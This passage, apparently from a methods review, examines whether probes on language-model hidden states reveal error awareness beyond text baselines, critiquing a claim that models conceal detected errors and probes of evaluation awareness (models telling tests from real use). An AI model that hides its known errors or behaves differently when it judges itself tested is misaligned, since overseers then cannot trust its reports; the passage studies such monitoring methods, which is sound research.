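Suppose a dataset contains steps of the form "a × b = c", and half of them are valid. Anyone who can multiply can label every step correctly, so the text contains the full one bit of information about each label. A logistic regression on word counts will do no better than guessing on new steps, because validity depends on how the three numbers are related, not on which numbers occur. Now suppose the language model computes a × b as it processes the step, and one number in its hidden state is the absolute difference between c and a × b. A logistic regression on the hidden states could then label every step correctly. The hidden states contain no more information than the text, but logistic regression can use more of it.

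The theory of *usable information* makes this precise. It fixes a class V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let f(y | x) be the probability that a predictor f gives to the true label y when its input is x. The uncertainty that remains after the best predictor in the class has seen the input is

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(y | x)

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best predictor that ignores the input:

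I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In the multiplication example, the uncertainty H_V(Y) is 1 bit. Word counts leave it at 1 bit, so their usable information is 0. The hidden states reduce the uncertainty to almost 0, so their usable information is almost 1 bit.

If the predictor family V contains every possible function, usable information equals the mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues use. If V is limited, computation can make inaccessible information usable. A gap between states and text then measures computation that the model has already done for the probe, which answers Pimentel and colleagues' worry that probing reveals nothing about the model. A claim about usable information is also incomplete unless it names the predictors. An experiment can show that logistic regression gets more usable information from the states than from word counts, which is a much narrower claim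 than that the error is invisible in the text.

### What the states add to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Probing*, extended this theory to the question of what hidden states R add once a predictor already has the baseline's features B:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

This has the same form as the gain Pimentel and colleagues defined, but with limited predictors in place of ideal ones. In practice, researchers train one predictor on the baseline features and another on the baseline features plus the hidden states, then compare the two on new problems. Most report the difference in AUROC or accuracy instead of bits.

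Comparing a probe's score with a text baseline's score does not show whether the probe adds information to the baseline. Suppose half of all wrong traces are unusually long, the other half contain an arithmetic slip, and right traces have neither feature. A text baseline that flags only long traces has an AUROC of 0.75, and so does a probe that flags only slips, but combining them raises the AUROC to 1. If the probe also flagged only long traces, it would still score 0.75, but combining it with the baseline would add nothing.

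The combined predictor also has to preserve the information in the baseline features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that earlier versions of the work failed to do this. They used principal component analysis to compress 24,576 numbers from the hidden states together with a few simple features. In one dataset, the simple features kept 0.011% of the weight, so the predictor was in effect using the hidden states alone. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards.

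### From length to language models

The weakest common baseline is the length of the trace. Wrong traces are often longer, and the way researchers collect the data sometimes exaggerates the difference. On grade-school word problems, Kirin found that three measures of length alone predicted the final label with an AUROC of 0.687. But the model had been allowed only 224 tokens per solution, and many solutions were marked wrong because they reached that limit before finishing. When Kirin repeated the experiment on other problems, 60.6% of solutions counted as correct at 224 tokens, while at 448 tokens 94.2% of those with a readable answer were correct. Kirin had also cut off some solutions just before the correct number appeared, to keep the answer out of the probe's input, so the length of the remaining text depended on the label.

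Another baseline uses word counts, usually weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Some versions also count short sequences of words. In its basic form, TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by log(N / n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in every text therefore gets a weight of zero. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the weighted counts. This baseline can learn that "wait" is associated with wrong answers or "triangle" with hard problems, but it can't check a calculation.

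Researchers can instead choose features by hand, such as the number of sentences that return to an earlier step, and train gradient-boosted trees on them. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Unlike logistic regression, it can learn combinations of features by itself, for example that a long trace is a bad sign only if it contains no checks.

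Sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a pre-trained network that represent the meaning of a text, are richer than counts of words or short sequences but do not always predict better. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) predicted three things about a user's request to an AI assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing, and whether it changes something in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three parts were right. Accuracy was 83.3% with word counts, 86.0% with counts of short word and character sequences, and 84.1% with embeddings from a model called E5. Linear probes on four language models reached 92.5% to 94.8%.

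The labels in that experiment follow from the wording of the request, so the probes' advantage comes entirely from usability. That advantage grew when Choo and colleagues tested 220 requests with misleading cues. For example, one question is about a report titled "Current Stock" but already includes the number asked for. The text baselines fell to between 36% and 39%, and the probes to between 58% and 62%.

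The most capable text-only baselines are language models that read the trace. Researchers either train one on the same labels as the probe or prompt one for a verdict. Prompting is easier but puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because the model gets only a description of what the probe learned from thousands of examples. Researchers can also run the text through a different language model and probe that model's hidden states. This baseline is still text-only because the second model receives only the words, and it uses the same kind of input as the original probe.

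A more capable baseline does not always score higher, especially when training data are scarce, so the safest approach is to try several and compare the probe with the best one. A fair baseline also needs the same training labels, problem statement and part of the trace as the probe.

### The claim of hidden error awareness

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) claim that models detect their own errors internally and conceal them in what they write. Their main evidence is a comparison between a probe and a text baseline.

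They asked models to solve problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in numbered steps. They ran each trace, together with its problem, through the model and took the hidden state at the last token. They trained a logistic regression on 100 problems to predict whether the final answer was wrong, chose the layer by cross-validation on the same problems, and tested on 200 others. The AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 for the four other models that they tested on separate problems.

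Yuan and colleagues then repeated the prediction for Qwen2.5-3B using only the first step. A probe on the hidden state scored 0.787, and a TF-IDF classifier on the text of that step scored 0.590. They call the difference of 0.197 the concealment gap. They add that right and wrong traces did not differ significantly in length or number density, and that almost none contained hedging. When asked, the model rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong traces, the model gave a rating of at least 4 while the probe put the chance of error above one half.

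The comparison is unfair to the TF-IDF classifier, which received only the words of the first step, while the hidden state at the end of that step reflects both the problem and the step. A first step such as "let x be the number of red marbles" could begin the solution to an easy problem or a very hard one, and only the probe had access to the rest of the question. In David's data, which also came from MATH, knowing only whether a problem was in the easy or the hard group would have given an AUROC of about 0.77. So a probe could plausibly reach 0.787 on these traces by recognising hard problems, without detecting any errors. A fair baseline would receive both the problem and the first step, and a baseline with the problem alone would show how much the first step contributes.

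Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built a set of tests for methods of analysing reasoning traces, warn of another form of this flaw, which they call text inversion. Even if a test withholds the beginning of a trace from every method, a probe has an advantage because the hidden states of later tokens contain information about the missing text.

The text classifier was also weak. If it had the same 100 training problems as the probe, it had to learn which of several thousand words matter from 100 short passages. The probe used hidden states from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

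The numbers are also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.634 to 0.840 for the first-step probe, which is about as wide as the gap between the probe and the text classifier. They give no interval for the text classifier or for the difference. They report the probe's score of 0.787 with a sample of 89 traces in one table and 200 in another. With 89 traces, about half of them wrong, an AUROC near chance has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the text classifier's 0.590 would be compatible with values from 0.47 to 0.71.

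The paper's best-known figure, 0.95, has no text baseline. It comes from the end of the whole trace, so it isn't comparable with 0.590, which is based only on the words of the first step. In the analysis with 89 traces, the whole-trace probe scored only 0.80, and the paper does not explain the difference. A text baseline for whole traces might reveal a simple cue. The experiments stopped generation at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the grading probably counted traces cut off before the answer line as wrong. A text baseline could detect the missing line, and the hidden state at the last token would almost certainly reflect it too. This cue could also explain why the probe did nearly as well with 20 training problems as with 100, though nobody has tested that explanation.

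Yuan and colleagues illustrate hidden awareness with a problem about a farmer whose 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day. The model correctly works out 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 to get the total for a week. The probe gives the trace an error score of 0.932, while the model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5. The error is at odds with the confidence rating, but it isn't hidden, because anyone who reads the solution can see that it multiplies by 30 instead of 7.

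Their data support the narrower claim that a logistic regression predicts the final label better from first-step hidden states than from first-step word counts. They do not show that the hidden states contain information missing from the text.

### Eleven features of the text

Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe with a stronger text baseline and found a much smaller difference. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. Their probe was a small transformer that predicted the final label from the hidden states of two layers, taken at one token in every step of the trace. The text baseline used gradient-boosted trees on eleven features of the trace, including the number and length of its sentences, the frequency of checking and backtracking, and the position of the final answer.

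The criterion was set before any probe was evaluated: a probe would count as using information from the hidden states only if its AUROC beat the best text baseline by at least 0.05, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero. The probe scored 0.81 for both models, while the text baseline scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Both differences were above zero but below the 0.05 margin.

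They also ran a form of conditional probing by adding the probe's score to the eleven text features. The AUROC rose, and the interval for the increase excluded zero, so the probe adds information that these features lack. That information could be the difficulty of the question, as in the study by Yuan and colleagues, because the hidden states reflect the problem as well as the trace, and the features describe only the trace. The features also don't measure whether any line of the mathematics is valid, so the increase might disappear with a baseline that read the solution.

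A logistic regression on the same eleven features scored lower than the trees. If Subhnil and colleagues had used only the logistic regression as a baseline, the hidden states would have looked more valuable, even with the same probe.

The margin of 0.05 is a convention, and a smaller but reliable improvement may still be worth having. A probe can be useful even if a text reader does equally well, because it reuses hidden states the model has already computed. But that doesn't show that the model represents errors that are missing from its text.

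### Four readers of the same 48 tokens

Kirin's study shows how much the conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped transformer with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It was given artificial logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. Kirin probed the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each solution, using only solutions that had not stated an answer by that point. The test set had 412 solutions to 165 puzzles, and 45 of the solutions were wrong.

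| Predictor | AUROC | Probe's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | |
| Probability of the sampled tokens | 0.515 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.641 | 0.118 (0.032 to 0.206) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.552 | 0.206 (0.074 to 0.324) |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.770 | −0.012 (−0.081 to 0.054) |

Kirin trained DeBERTa, a model built for understanding text, to predict correctness from the same tokens, and it matched the probe. The fine-tuned Qwen model, also a language model, did worse than word counts. Without the DeBERTa baseline, hidden states would have appeared to have a clear advantage over text alone.

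DeBERTa's score depends on which answer is graded. The model that wrote the solutions sometimes kept writing after its first answer and gave another, and Kirin originally graded the last one. When the labels were based on the first answer, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. With only 45 wrong solutions, one fine-tuned classifier's score is not a reliable estimate of how well errors can be detected from the text alone.

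Kirin therefore generated solutions to 1,164 harder puzzles and graded the first answer. On these, simple facts about the puzzle, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof, predicted correctness about as well as hidden states combined with token probabilities. When those facts were included in both predictors, adding hidden states to word counts raised the AUROC by only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050. Word counts also did as well as the probe at telling a right solution from a wrong one to the same puzzle. In most of those pairs, the wrong solution stated its answer sooner. Kirin suggests that word counts and the probe both mainly detect when a model reaches a conclusion too quickly, which affects the wording.

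### Predictions before the first word

Before the model has written anything, the only text is the question, so a baseline that reads the question has exactly the same input as the probe. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared the two on factual questions to see whether hidden states reveal that a model is about to give a wrong answer.

Kazei wrote 784 questions, including obscure ones that models were likely to get wrong even though the answers had probably been in their training data. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the question, and Kazei compared it with the best of four baselines. One used word counts, another used numerical features such as question length, and the other two added the question's subject area and expected difficulty.

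A probe on Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about events before the model's training cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions. These differences are no larger than the variation between rounds of cross-validation. They may also slightly favour the probe, because Kazei reported the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines.

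Hidden states helped more when the probe predicted what the model would do. Among questions that the model either refused or answered wrongly, they improved the prediction of a refusal by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, and only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei argues that the state just before the first word must reflect whether the model will refuse, because the model itself produces the refusal, but that the model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

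But the gain for correctness can be large. On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, hidden states improved the prediction by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. A larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 5.8 points, so size does not explain the difference. When Kazei moved the Llama probe between datasets without retraining, it also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may be the cause. Meta looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to refuse them, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

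All four baselines are simple, and a language model that read the question might have done better than any of them. But their simplicity can't easily explain why the gain on the same questions was over five times as large for Llama as for the small Qwen model.

### Important steps and other targets

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) report a large advantage for hidden states on another task, predicting whether a step in a correct solution is important, meaning the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. To find the important steps, they deleted steps in an order based on how strongly each one influenced later steps, as measured by the model's gradients, and asked the model for an answer.

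Nikankin and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a step was important from its hidden states, averaged over the step's tokens. The probe was at least 80% accurate on data where half the steps were important. Predictions from the text alone were less accurate, whether they used word counts, sentence embeddings or ModernBERT, a language model that the researchers trained for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received instructions but no training examples, reached 60% at most. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text alone is probably not enough to identify important steps.

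Two of their other results complicate this conclusion. First, the probe lost 10 to 20 points when they computed a step's hidden states without the preceding text, so much of its success came from having the context. ModernBERT also improved when it received the context. Second, when they ran one model's solutions through a different model and probed that second model, accuracy was about as high as before. The second model received only the text of the solutions, without the first model's internal states, so the text was sufficient for a model with enough capacity and a probe trained on the right labels. Nikankin and colleagues interpret this result as showing that importance is not specific to one model.

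Ivanova and colleagues used nine tasks to compare three kinds of probe with a TF-IDF word-count classifier and with GPT-5.2 reading the text. Most of the tasks concern what a model will do next, whether a hint or a stated preference influenced it, or how its answers vary between attempts. On six of the nine, the best probe or word-count classifier beat the best version of GPT-5.2.

In one task, the methods had to predict whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues matched the positive and negative examples by length, because longer traces are more likely to be near their end. Probes trained on other subjects had an AUROC above 0.90, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, since it predicted an imminent stop for nearly every example. But TF-IDF also clearly beat GPT-5.2, so at least some of the signal was in the words, and GPT-5.2 did not use it. Ivanova and colleagues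 caution that other prompts or models might do better.

They also tested how well each method transfers to new kinds of question. In another task, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and the methods had to tell whether the model had deferred to the professor or reached the answer independently. The score was the true positive rate times the true negative rate, which is 0.25 for random guessing. On familiar types of question, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, a linear probe 0.66 and TF-IDF 0.65. On questions about everyday physics, TF-IDF fell to 0.40 and the zero-shot version of GPT-5.2 to 0.46, while a probe that weighs all the tokens of the trace scored 0.67. Hidden states may therefore offer an advantage on new kinds of question that a test on familiar data would not show.

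However, scores that depend on a threshold can exaggerate differences between methods. In a task about whether Gemma 3 27B would issue a command to delete itself after repeated criticism, linear probes scored well above GPT-5.2 on the same measure. But their AUROCs were similar, so the methods ranked the examples about equally well and differed mainly in where they set the threshold.

### When hidden states have an advantage

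These studies disagree largely because they use different baselines. The gap between probe and baseline is large where the text classifier did not see the problem, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, or where a language model had no training examples, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For correctness, the gap shrinks to a few hundredths when the baseline uses hand-built features and boosted trees, and Kirin found no reliable gap between the probe and the best baseline given the same tokens.

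The advantage of hidden states over same-input baselines also seems to depend on the kind of label. Any competent reader can tell from the text whether 260 × 30 is the right calculation for a week. Other labels depend on the model's training, such as whether it will refuse a request or has learned who won an award in 1968. Someone who sees only the question about the award can at best estimate how well known the fact is. The advantage is clearest for labels that depend on the model, in Kazei's results for refusals and for Llama's factual knowledge. Predicting whether a model will solve a mathematics problem probably involves both the text and the model, since it depends on the steps already written and on what the model can do next.

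Probing a second model, as Nikankin and colleagues did, would help separate the two. If another model's hidden states predict the errors in a trace equally well, the probe is detecting something that a good reader could find in the text. If the original model's states predict them better, and the other model is at least as capable, the original probably has information about itself that other models can't easily recover. None of the correctness studies described here made this comparison.

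A probe could clearly outperform every text-only baseline by detecting a problem's difficulty rather than a reasoning error, because difficulty can be easier to decode from a hidden state than from the text. Ruling this out requires comparing attempts at equally difficult problems.

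## Difficulty, length, format and the model's own judgement

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems ten times each. It solves each of the 50 easy problems in nine of its ten attempts, and each of the 50 hard problems in one of ten. A probe gives every trace of an easy problem the same low error score and every trace of a hard problem the same high score, so its scores can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

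The 500 right traces and 500 wrong ones form 250,000 pairs. In 81% of them, the right trace is from an easy problem and the wrong one is from a hard problem, so the probe orders them correctly. In another 18%, both traces are from equally difficult problems and get the same score, so each pair counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within any single problem, all attempts get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50.

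This probe would pass a shuffled-label control because difficulty is associated with the labels. Difficulty is a *confound*, a property that correlates with the label and can produce the probe's score by itself. Length, format and the model's judgement of its own answer can also be confounds, and a remedy that works for one may fail for another.

### Attempts at the same problem

Bulut splits the pooled score into two parts:

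pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs whose traces come from the same problem. In the example, each problem contributes nine such pairs, so λ is 900 out of 250,000, or 0.36%. A probe that also ordered the attempts at every problem perfectly, but did no better between problems, would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002. The pooled score is therefore almost useless for testing whether a probe can distinguish good from bad attempts at the same problem.

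The most direct remedy is to compare only correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. This controls for everything the attempts share, including the question's difficulty, topic and wording. It works only for problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it gives no information about errors on problems that the model always fails. The attempts can still differ in length, style and confidence.

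Bulut used this comparison to check David's result, in which a probe predicted the final label after four tokens. Bulut closely reconstructed the experiment on public reasoning traces and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849, almost the same as David's 0.84. Within problems, the AUROC was 0.496 and was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested along the trace.

A probe trained on pooled data learns whatever separates right from wrong traces most easily, which may well be problem difficulty. The hidden states may therefore still contain information about the attempt, even though this probe failed to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem. To check, Bulut tried another probe that targeted differences between attempts at the same problem. The average effect was small and concentrated in three problems that the model rarely failed.

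In a separate test on two small models, Bulut used a baseline based only on the question and which model was answering. Adding fifteen measures of the first 512 tokens, some computed from hidden states, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

Yuan and colleagues tested their claim that models are aware of their own errors by generating five traces for each of 50 problems and comparing the probe's error scores for right and wrong traces of the same problem. Cohen's d in the table below is the difference between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation.

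| Model | Cohen's d | Mean score, wrong traces | Mean score, right traces | Mixed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.561 | 0.363 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.391 | 0.154 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.481 | 0.278 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.502 | 0.454 | 18 |

The paper's text gives d as ranging from 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match these figures. The table shows a moderate difference for three models and almost none for the 14B model. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The same probe on the same 3B model had a pooled AUROC of 0.95, so most of its apparent ability seems to come from differences between problems.

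For a 7B reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, d was −0.30, meaning that correct traces had higher error scores, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that 14 mixed problems were too few to show the effect. But they had only 13 for Qwen2.5-7B, and they count its d of 0.63 as confirmation. Both estimates are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

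Miglani and colleagues used the within-problem comparison in their study of diffusion models that write code. In their first comparison, the within-problem AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across six models. In follow-up experiments, they also subtracted from each hidden state the average over all attempts at the same problem before fitting the probe, so that it couldn't learn a fixed difference between easy and hard problems. DiffuCoder-7B then reached the 0.842 reported earlier.

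The method can exclude much of the data. Miglani and colleagues had five attempts at each of 120 problems, but only 19 problems had both a passing and a failing attempt.

On logic puzzles, Kirin's probe scored the correct solution above the incorrect one in 74% of pairs from the same question. The test had only 73 pairs, and the same comparison on grade-school mathematics was inconclusive. Kirin's result on the puzzles is clearly better than chance, unlike Bulut's result after four tokens. However, Kirin's probe seems to detect how soon the model commits to an answer.

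### Matching on difficulty

If a dataset has only one trace per problem, researchers can match right and wrong traces from different problems of similar difficulty. David's separate scores for easy and hard problems are a coarse form of matching, since difficulty still varies within each group. Finer groups would remove more of the confounding effect of difficulty but leave fewer pairs in each group.

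Matching also depends on how the researcher measures difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty as the share of eight language models that failed it. The paper compares this measure with human-derived difficulty labels using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.54 on two collections of competition mathematics problems. Traces matched on human labels may therefore come from problems that differ a lot in how difficult they are for a model.

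The most relevant measure of difficulty is how often the model itself solves the problem, but a few attempts give only a rough estimate. For example, a model that solves a problem 50% of the time has a 31% chance of solving it at least three times in four attempts. A researcher who has generated several attempts per problem can usually compare attempts at the same problem directly, without matching.

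### Length and residualisation

Bao and colleagues also found that solutions to harder problems tend to be longer, even when the answers are correct. For each model, they took only the problems it had solved and measured difficulty by how many of the other models failed. The average correlation between solution length and difficulty was 0.48 on one collection and 0.59 on the other. A probe that detects length would therefore tend to flag hard problems, including those the model got right.

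Researchers can match traces by length, or they can use *residualisation*. This means fitting a regression that predicts the data from the suspected confounds, subtracting the prediction, and using what remains. For a hidden state h and a list of confounds c, such as length and number of answer options, the residual is

r = h − (a + B · c)

where the regression chooses the vector a and the matrix B to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researcher then trains a new probe on r. The same method works for a single number, such as a probe's score or a count of words.

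Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, controlled for output length when testing hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", which many people read as signs that a model is unsure. For Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 problems, the number of hedging expressions predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.807. After residualisation on output length, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly below chance. The hedging count had mostly been measuring length, because long solutions contain more words of every kind.

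Length was a strong predictor, with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500 in all eight model settings that Althoubi tested. A biased grader can inflate such scores if it tends to mark long answers wrong whatever their content. Althoubi treats length as a real signal because the grader compared only the final number or option letter with the reference, so the length of the solution could not directly affect the grade. The one exception was answers that the grader could not match to any option, which counted as wrong and tended to be long.

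Length predicts wrong answers, but it doesn't necessarily detect errors in the reasoning. Althoubi suggests that length works well as a predictor on open-ended mathematics because harder problems there tend to have longer solutions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, compared with 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

The fall to 0.474 can also be interpreted in more than one way. A solution may be long because the model expressed doubt about a step, went back and tried again, in which case correcting for length also removes some of the signal the researcher was looking for. The result also depends on how length is corrected for. When Althoubi divided the number of hedging expressions by length instead of using a linear regression, the AUROC was 0.611. Division assumes that hedging grows in proportion to length, while a linear regression also allows a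 constant term and fits the slope to the data. Length accounts for most of the original score under both corrections, but only division leaves some signal.

Residualisation assumes that the researcher has measured the confound, that the regression describes its effect correctly, and that the confound is not a consequence of what the probe is meant to detect. It can also fail when a confound is too closely tied to the label.

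### Three reasoning types from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether a language model uses different internal processes for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). They gave 250 tasks of each type to Qwen3-14B. The deductive tasks all came from LogiQA 2.0, the inductive tasks all came from ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions), and the abductive tasks all came from αNLI, in which the model picks the more likely explanation for two observations.

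A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy (permutation test, p < 0.0002). But a probe for the name of the dataset was necessarily just as accurate, because the two labels group the examples identically. The hidden state came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues then used residualisation to remove the effects of the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three types. They conclude that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks.

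The same drop would have occurred if the model did use three different kinds of reasoning, so the result does not support that conclusion. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 2 or 4 for deductive tasks, 7 or 9 for inductive tasks and 12 or 14 for abductive tasks. A regression on dataset identity predicts the averages, 3, 8 and 13. Subtracting them leaves −1 or +1 for every type, so no probe on this number can distinguish the types. Because each type has its own dataset, the regression removes any difference between their averages, whether it comes from format, vocabulary or reasoning.

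Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may have removed real signal along with the format, a problem called *over-correction*. They suggest repeating the analysis without the dataset as a regressor, but that would not settle the question, because differences in vocabulary and subject would remain. When they compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both offer four options, the probe was still almost perfect.

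In another of their checks, a classifier given only whether a task had two or four options was 33.3% accurate. This is odd because only the αNLI tasks have two options, so it should have identified all of those and half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 67%.

The experiment shows that a perfect probe score is not evidence for separate kinds of reasoning when each kind comes from its own dataset. Testing whether they are separate would require different kinds of reasoning within one dataset and format. Error probes have a milder version of this problem when most correct traces come from an easy dataset and most incorrect ones from a hard dataset. If every dataset contains both correct and incorrect traces, removing dataset identity leaves the differences within each dataset, so some of the error signal can remain.

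### Rewritten prompts and altered programs

Researchers can also break the link between format and label by changing the data, without subtracting anything from the hidden states. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually look for this ability by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from user messages, but benchmark questions also differ in format, with numbered options and fixed templates.

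Devbunova varied purpose and format separately. The data included benchmark questions, ordinary user messages, and user messages that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. For the fourth combination, a test in casual form, Devbunova used the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The user messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova selected a sample with a matching distribution of lengths.

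The table gives the share of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format. It did very well on the kinds of text it was trained on, but it classified 94.5% of the user messages rewritten with benchmark structure as tests, and none of the MuTual lines. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without that structure had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe responded to the template, not the style.

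Training on all four kinds reduced the error on rewritten messages to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this to mean that the second probe learned the purpose of the prompt. It may instead have learned to recognise the four sources, since all the casual test prompts came from MuTual and all the rewritten messages came from a single language model. Testing it on casual test prompts from another source would help distinguish these explanations. The evidence against the first probe is stronger, because the rewriting changed the format but kept the user's request.

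Small edits to programs offer a comparable test for errors. Miglani and colleagues made small changes to correct code, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and ran the tests to see which versions still passed. They compared passing and failing versions with the same kind of edit, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting an edit. DiffuCoder's hidden states separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. Differences in length and style can hardly explain these scores. Both are lower than the 0.842 for DiffuCoder's own attempts, but the experiments used different data, and inserted errors may differ from the mistakes a model makes when writing a program.

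### Testing on new datasets

Testing a probe on a new dataset can reveal that it relies on a quirk of its training data, but only if the new dataset lacks that quirk. In most mathematics collections, hard problems tend to need long solutions, so a probe that detects difficulty or length could transfer from one collection to another. Zhang and colleagues' successful transfer between MATH and GSM8K does not rule out that their probe detects difficulty or length.

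In Althoubi's experiments, length transferred only partly from MATH-500 to other benchmarks. Its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, and for most models it fell more than that of any other signal.

A failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues applied their MATH probes to ARC-Challenge and got AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55 for the 3B and 7B Qwen models. They suggest that errors in different subjects correspond to different directions in the hidden states, but a probe that had learned what makes a MATH problem hard would fail in the same way. For the 3B model, a probe trained on ARC also scored only 0.54 on held-out questions, so the hidden states may contain little information about ARC errors that a probe of this kind could detect.

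### When the model's verdict is wrong

A model may also be more confident in some attempts at a problem than in others, and a probe may detect this confidence. Miglani and colleagues compared their probe with the average uncertainty of DiffuCoder's token predictions, which needs no probe. The uncertainty measure scored 0.838 and the probe 0.842. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes programs from left to right, the probability of the finished program scored 0.703 and the probe 0.677.

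A model's judgement of its own answer is usually right, so it is difficult to tell whether a probe detects correctness or only that judgement. If a model accepts 80% of its right answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones, a probe that detects only this verdict would have an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by looking at the answers the model misjudges.

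Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. From each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct, yes or no. Lu kept only pairs in which the model gave at least 70% probability to one verdict for both answers. This gives four kinds of answer:

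| | Model accepts it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

For example, one model calculated 14 × 14 as 197 and gave an 86% probability that this was correct, so this answer belongs in cell C. Answers in A and D can't show whether a probe detects correctness or the model's verdict, because either kind of probe would rank A above D. In the conflict cases, B and C, a probe for correctness should rank B higher, while a probe for the verdict should rank C higher.

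Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before asking for a verdict. In the simplest test, Lu subtracted the average state of wrong answers from that of right answers, without using the verdicts, and used the difference as a linear probe. Lu then used the probes fitted on mathematics to rank answers about films, and vice versa. In all eight cases the probe ranked C above B, with AUROCs for this ordering between 0.567 and 0.874, so the probes had followed the model's opinion even though they were fitted to correctness.

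Lu also calculated separate directions for the verdict and for correctness. With μ standing for the average hidden state in each cell, they are

W_verdict = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

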